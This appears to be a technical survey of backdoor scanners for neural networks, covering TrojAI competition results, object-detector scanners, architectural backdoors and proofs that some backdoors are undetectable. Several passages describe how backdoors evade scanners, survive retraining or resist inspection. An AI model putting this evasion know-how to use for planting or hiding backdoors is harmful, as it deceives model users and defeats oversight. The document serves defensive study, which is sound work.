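ABS scored above the threshold for all seven backdoors it could scan, while Neural Cleanse and TABOR each did so for six of eight. TABOR hardly differed from Neural Cleanse here, although in TABOR's own paper it found all 100 backdoors and Neural Cleanse missed 43. Trigger size may explain the discrepancy. The triggers here covered nine pixels of a 32-by-32 image by default, and Neural Cleanse works best on small triggers. The TABOR paper used triggers covering up to a fifth of the image. TABOR was also the slowest, at about 70 minutes per model compared with about 30 for each of the others.

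These averages don't show how many models each scanner detected. TABOR's average of 2.01 for the backdoor that survives retraining could easily mean that it missed half the models with that backdoor. The comparison also has no scores for clean models, and ABS's high scores are hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. In round 2 of the IARPA competition, ABS wrongly flagged 39% of clean models when Liu and colleagues set it to miss few patches.

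### The TrojAI programme

The IARPA competition was part of TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes the largest test of scanners on models that the scanners' developers hadn't built. Test teams, led by the US standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The early rounds covered image classifiers. Later rounds added text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to nine billion parameters.

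In each round, NIST gave the research teams some labelled models for developing their scanners and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted programs that NIST ran on its own computers without an internet connection, so researchers couldn't inspect the test models or adjust a scan by hand. But they could submit again about every 12 hours, which let them gradually fit a scanner to the test set. NIST kept a further set of models to measure this effect.

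The early rounds mainly used the cross-entropy loss, which grows with the confidence of a wrong answer. Answering "50%" for every model gives a loss of 0.693, and IARPA's goal was half of that. The modified ABS, which also rewards a higher output for the target label, was entered in rounds 1 to 4, and Liu has published its code. Liu and colleagues report its results on the secret test models of three rounds.

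| Round | ABS, loss | ABS with EX-RAY, loss | ABS, AUC | ABS with EX-RAY, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.324 | 0.736 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.323 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.322 | 0.549 | 0.902 |

In round 2, ABS alone had a barely lower loss than answering "50%" every time. Its loss was clearly higher than that baseline in round 4, when triggers could depend on position and there were fewer clean images. ABS combined with EX-RAY ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3, but Liu and colleagues had tuned the combination on about 1,000 labelled models per round, which a buyer with one unknown model can't do.

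Teams reached similar or higher scores on other tasks. PICCOLO ranked first in two text rounds, with an AUC of around 0.9. One scanner for malware detectors reached 0.99. Another, for agents that have to avoid lava in a simple game, also reached 0.99, and it still scored 0.98 in a new version of the game without adjustment. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in a language-model round whose test set contained only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, random guessing would rank them perfectly about once in 924 tries, so BAIT clearly detected something real, but 12 models are too few to establish its error rate.

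The test sets also excluded weak backdoors. In BAIT's round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The test teams later ran the round's best scanners on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Four scanners had scored 1.00 on the official test set, and the worst of them fell to roughly random guessing on these models. On models that answer questions about a text, however, weaker triggers caused a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. A perfect score on strong backdoors therefore doesn't guarantee that a scanner will find weak ones, although weak ones aren't always harder to find.

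Reese and colleagues conclude that scanners easily overfit to their training models or to the particular features of a round. Many scanners worked well on new network designs and source datasets, but were extremely sensitive to changes in learning rate, training time, model accuracy, trigger type and noise. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because of natural triggers and ordinary errors.

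They also compare two general approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models when clean and backdoored examples were available for reference, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. But they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models and think they require too much computation. BAIT's perfect score is consistent with this, because that round used fixed sentences as triggers and targets, whereas newer attacks can use abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

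### Combining scanners

If two scanners made independent errors and each had the rates in the example above, alarms from both would multiply the odds of a backdoor by 19 × 19 = 361. The chance that the flagged model has a backdoor would then be 27%, compared with 1.9% after one alarm. But real scanners often make the same errors. Neural Cleanse and ABS both found deer antlers, and both flagged the model with the blue octagons. Agreement between two trigger searches is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. A weight analysis is more likely to add new evidence because it doesn't search for patterns that fool the model.

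In TrojAI, combining several scanners improved results on the test models, and combinations from different teams did better than combinations from a single team. Reese and colleagues add that the benefit varied on the models held back to check for overfitting.

Combining defences can also make evasion harder. Pang and colleagues adapted an attack to evade STRIP, the filter that checks incoming images, by training the model to ignore very transparent copies of the trigger. ABS then found working patches for all ten classes of the adapted model. Pang and colleagues explain that the training needed to evade STRIP had made the model easier to detect with ABS.

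Pang and colleagues also found that two scanners can disagree about a repaired model. Before the repair, ABS found a small, effective patch only for the backdoor's target class. The researchers then removed the backdoor by retraining the model on correctly labelled images containing the trigger. Neural Cleanse judged the repaired model clean, but ABS found small patches for all ten classes, each working on about 94% of images. The researchers conclude that the repair had introduced new weaknesses. A user who gets these results has probably removed the planted backdoor but still has a model that small patches can fool.

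### From 94% to 50% on object detectors

An object detector finds several objects in one picture and reports a class and a bounding box for each. This multiplies the possibilities a scanner has to check, because a trigger can make the detector miss an object, misclassify it or report one that isn't there. According to Reese and colleagues, Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 50 hours to scan one such model, while the competition allowed ten minutes.

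ODSCAN, from one of the TrojAI teams, reduces the work by first selecting a few likely pairs of victim and target classes. For each pair, it searches for a polygon that changes boxes to the target class when placed near the victim object, gradually focusing on the boxes that respond most strongly. A model without a backdoor can also react to such a polygon, so ODSCAN then checks how often the polygon works and how confident the detector is in the changed boxes.

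ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy on 304 clean models and 290 with backdoors of six kinds, all from two TrojAI rounds. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61%. ODSCAN ranked second in round 10 with an AUC of 0.951, behind a customised version of ODSCAN, and first in round 13 with 0.926. Because the models came from NIST, this was a stricter test than most scanners have passed.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (August 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested ODSCAN on scene-level backdoors, in which one trigger affects every object in the picture. One attack hides all the objects, another fills the scene with objects that don't exist, and a third assigns every object to one class. They trained 216 backdoored and 72 clean models, using two detector designs and two datasets. This gave 12 settings, each with 18 backdoored and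 18 clean models. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50% in every setting because half of the models were clean.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. ODSCAN looks for a change from one particular class to another, but these backdoors lack either a particular victim class or a particular target class. It also assumes a single-colour patch, but triggers can be patterned, like a chessboard. Giving it more search steps didn't help. Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor's scanner with its published settings, and ODSCAN's developers might have adapted it to patterned patches. But a buyer who knows nothing about the trigger would have to use the scanner in much the same way.

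Their own method, DistScan, doesn't look for a trigger. A detector first produces a large number of tentative boxes, and a later step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. DistScan counts the classes of the tentative boxes on clean images and compares their shares B with the class shares R in the training data:

D = ½ KL(B ‖ A) + ½ KL(R ‖ A), where A = (B + R) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the training data has 60% cars, 30% people and 10% bicycles, a model that predicts 58%, 31% and 11% has a D of about 0.0002, while one that predicts 40%, 30% and 30% has a D of about 0.036. Wang and colleagues argue that poisoning shifts the predicted shares even when no trigger is present.

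DistScan's accuracy averaged 97.0% over the 12 settings, and was 96.3% on each of the two dataset-detector pairings the paper highlights. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test models. With 18 clean and 18 backdoored models, even random scores would average about 59% accuracy this way. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and DistScan's was at least 0.91 in every setting. In 18 further settings with other attacks and detector designs, DistScan's AUC averaged 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

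DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. It ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.0005. Raising this limit to 0.001 reduced accuracy for one detector design on the larger dataset from 95.4% to 67.6%. Using whole photographs instead of cropped objects had a similar effect. The method works without the model's weights, but it needs each class's share of the training data and the tentative boxes, which an online service wouldn't normally return.

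ODSCAN's accuracies of 94% and 50% can both be correct because they were measured on different collections of models. The 94% applies to object detectors with the kinds of backdoor that TrojAI planted, and it doesn't predict the result for a backdoor that affects the whole scene. Passing ODSCAN would not change the odds that a model has a scene-level backdoor, since backdoored models passed as often as clean ones in the test that gave 50%. Before relying on a published accuracy, a buyer needs to know which triggers and effects the test included, how strong the backdoors were, and whether the researchers chose the threshold before or after seeing the results.

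## What a clean scan cannot rule out

A clean scan means that the program searched one family of triggers and found nothing that stood out. The model may still have a backdoor with another kind of trigger. Better scanners can cover more kinds of trigger, but cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find by querying the model.

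### Coverage by type of trigger

The table shows which triggers six search-based scanners can find. "Yes" means the scanner detected most such backdoors in at least one substantial test. For UNICORN, it means the scanner rebuilt working triggers. "Partly" means the scanner needed special settings or gave mixed results, and "no" means it missed most of the backdoors. A dash means the scanner's main tests didn't include that type. Large patches cover more than about a tenth of the image, and input-dependent triggers change each picture differently, as WaNet's warping does.

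| Scanner | Small patches | Large patches | Filters | Input-dependent | Label-specific | Built into the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| TABOR | Yes | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| ABS | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | – |
| DeBackdoor | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| FeatureRE | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
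| UNICORN | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR both look mainly for patch triggers, so a buyer who runs both has checked for little else. A method can also miss a trigger of the type it covers if its assumptions don't hold. TABOR makes assumptions about the trigger's shape and position, and ABS relies on the backdoor working through a single neuron.

### Searching by effect instead of appearance

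FeatureRE and UNICORN are the main attempts to widen this coverage. Wang, Mei and colleagues developed FeatureRE after studying CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor. In these models, images with the trigger produced nearly the same values in a small group of late-layer features, whatever else the images showed. FeatureRE looks for such a group instead of a particular patch.

Let A be the network up to its last convolutional layer and B the rest. FeatureRE trains a helper network F that alters images, and searches for a mask m over the features:

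minimise ℓ(y, B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ t))

Here t is the average of the masked features over the altered images F(x). Overwriting those features in a clean image with t should be enough to produce label y. Without further limits, F could turn every image into one of the target class. The search therefore requires F to change the images only slightly, the masked features to stay nearly constant across altered images, and the mask to cover at most about 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if the overwritten features produce the label more than 80% of the time.

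Wang, Mei and colleagues compared it with TABOR and K-Arm, which concentrates its search on the most promising labels. The table shows how many of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models each method detected.

| Backdoor | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| WaNet warping | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| New trigger for each image | 3 | 2 | 19 |

FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models in each test. It needs about ten clean images per class, and its detection accuracy fell with fewer. Its detection accuracy also dropped from 98% to 65% on models trained to evade it. Those models classified 87.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.3% for ordinary backdoored models, so a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might have become suspicious.

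Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalise the stamping formula instead:

x_t = φ⁻¹(φ(x) ⊙ (1 − M) + Δ ⊙ M)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. For a sticker, φ leaves the image unchanged and the formula is the familiar one. But φ could also turn red, green and blue values into hue, saturation and brightness. A mask that covers only saturation, with a pattern of zero, would then turn every photograph grey, which no fixed sticker could do. The right φ isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains two networks to approximate φ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern.

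Across eight attacks, the triggers UNICORN rebuilt worked on 95.6% of images on average. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls UNICORN a robust solution based on that figure, but the figure doesn't show how often such a flexible search would also find a working trigger in a clean model.

### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also put the backdoor into the network's structure, for instance as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of such a model and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. The trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor after the same treatment.

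Trigger searches and weight statistics are poorly suited to this kind of backdoor. A query-based search such as DeBackdoor observes only the model's answers, so it might still find the backdoor if the trigger fits one of its templates. Comparing the network's structure with the published design is a more direct check and can expose an obvious extra branch. However, Childress and colleagues warn that more sophisticated changes often escape inspection, including those made when software converts the model for a particular device. In Langford's study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch.

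Nobody knows how common architectural backdoors are. Guardian, a commercial scanner, flagged 51,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face for about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues, some of them structures that resemble architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat these structures as suspected rather than confirmed backdoors because no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate them.

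### Why no scanner covers everything

A theorem by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, implies that adding more trigger families will never produce a universal scanner. In their setting, a coin toss decides whether an attacker poisons the training data, and the detector must determine which happened from the trained model and some clean samples. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector is also given the training set and the exact distribution of clean data.

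Real images have finitely many possible values, so detection becomes possible in principle with a large enough training set. For large images, the minimum number of training examples N is roughly

N ≥ √(β · |X| · ln(1 / 2α))

where |X| is the number of possible examples, α the error rate allowed and β the permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data. There are about 10^7,398 different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. With β = 0.01 and α = 10%, the training set would need more than 10^3,698 images.

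The theorem covers the worst case over all conceivable data, most of which looks nothing like real photographs. Detection can be easy under better conditions. Suppose the detector has the training set and knows what clean and poisoned images look like, and the two kinds never overlap. If a tenth of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 50 will include at least one 99.5% of the time. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in particular settings, but conclude that every working detector relies on assumptions about the attacker, whether or not its designers state them.

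### Backdoors that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who controls training and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can make a small change to an input that flips the model's answer. In the paper's example, the supplier of a bank's loan classifier could charge applicants for a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

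They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honestly trained model)| ≤ negligible

The two probabilities are the test's true positive and false positive rates. Because they are nearly equal, an alarm gives almost no evidence of whether the model has a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the strength of the protection. "Negligible" means that the difference between the two probabilities shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n.

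If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a counterpart that plants a backdoor undetectable by tests that can only query the model. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

So no improved version of B3D, AEVA or DeBackdoor can find every backdoor with a realistic number of queries. Testing accuracy won't help either, because without the key nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. For the backdoor in the proof, even someone with the weights can't do this, so a gradient-based trigger search would also fail to find the trigger. That person might still be able to tell from the weights that the model has a backdoor, because the theorem for queries doesn't cover inspecting the weights.

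The theorem doesn't imply that the backdoors people encounter in practice are undetectable. It assumes an attacker who controls the finished model, whereas scanners have found many backdoors that attackers could plant by poisoning data. It also describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't establish how hard detection is for a particular network.

The result for tests with full access is much narrower. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a backdoor can stay hidden from an efficient test that sees all the weights and the training data, but only in two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features. The proofs also need more specific assumptions about how hard certain problems are on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and in random graphs. They present this as a proof of concept, since developers normally train all the layers of a deep network. *Undetectable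 Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors designed to resist inspection in the parameters of ordinary image classifiers.

### When detection is provably possible

A defender who has a suspicious input as well as the model is in a better position. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this case as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker picks a function f, receives a random input as the trigger, and replaces f with a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

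With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

The defender learns a substitute from the model's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, then compares the two on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, these 200,000 inputs have at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor affects. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 1,000, the error in the proof is about 1.5%. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions or more, so the guarantee would apply to them only if the backdoor affected an extremely small share of inputs.

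Defence also depends on computing time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. For decision trees, defence can be faster than learning. If inputs are uniformly random bits, at most 0.1% of them reach depth 20 or more in a tree with 1,000 leaves. A backdoor that affects very few inputs almost always has to sit that deep, so the defender can flag inputs that reach that depth. However, if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general programs of moderate size.

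All these guarantees require the trigger to be random. If attackers could choose their own trigger, they could easily make the backdoor undetectable in this game.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors without detecting them, which they compare to washing one's hands without seeing the germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 30, and uses the program to compute 7 + 30 = 37, then 5 − 30 = 75, and finally 37 + 75 = 12, all modulo 100.

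Each question is random, so errors planted at 7 + 5 don't matter. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, and the majority answer over 101 repetitions is right about 99% of the time.

The researchers prove similar results for learned models, using only queries. When the true labels nearly follow certain simple rules, such as a shallow decision tree, they can clean the whole model. When the labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, they can clean one answer at a time. These assumptions are about the task, so the attacker can't break them by altering the model. But nobody has shown that the label "stop sign" is close to a simple formula of pixel values, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

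### What to combine with a scan

Records of a model's origin can reveal tampering that a scan misses. If the maker signs the file digitally, the buyer can check that no one has changed it since. A signature protects against a dishonest intermediary, but not against a dishonest maker or poisoned training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss having the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof has to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes the supplier considerably more work than training alone. This approach suits a customer renting computing power better than one paying for expertise.

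Retraining on clean data is another option. According to *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), it has generally worked better than pruning, which removes suspicious neurons. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), triggers still worked 32% of the time after pruning. The paper's own repair method lowered that rate to 19.9% on average, with a median of 9.7%, but only in models where it had already identified the right target label.

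A buyer whose scan came back clean has no trigger to test, so they can't measure whether retraining removed a backdoor. Retraining isn't guaranteed to work, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent version that further training by gradient descent leaves unchanged. A buyer could notice this by comparing the weights before and after retraining.

Run-time checks can stop a backdoor when someone uses the trigger. Februus, covered in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), cuts out a suspicious region of each image and fills the gap before classification. This suits triggers such as stickers, but not triggers that change the whole image. STRIP, another run-time check, can miss triggers that overlap the main object. Run-time checks also slow down every prediction.

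Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input can stop a small change from flipping the result. The user has to know roughly how large the attacker's change is, because too little noise leaves the backdoor working and too much spoils ordinary predictions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that averaging also fails if the model's answers are already wrong for all inputs close to a targeted one.

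An input caught at run time may reveal the trigger that the scan missed, which makes targeted repair possible. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for instance, proposes a removal method for language models that requires the defender to know the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.
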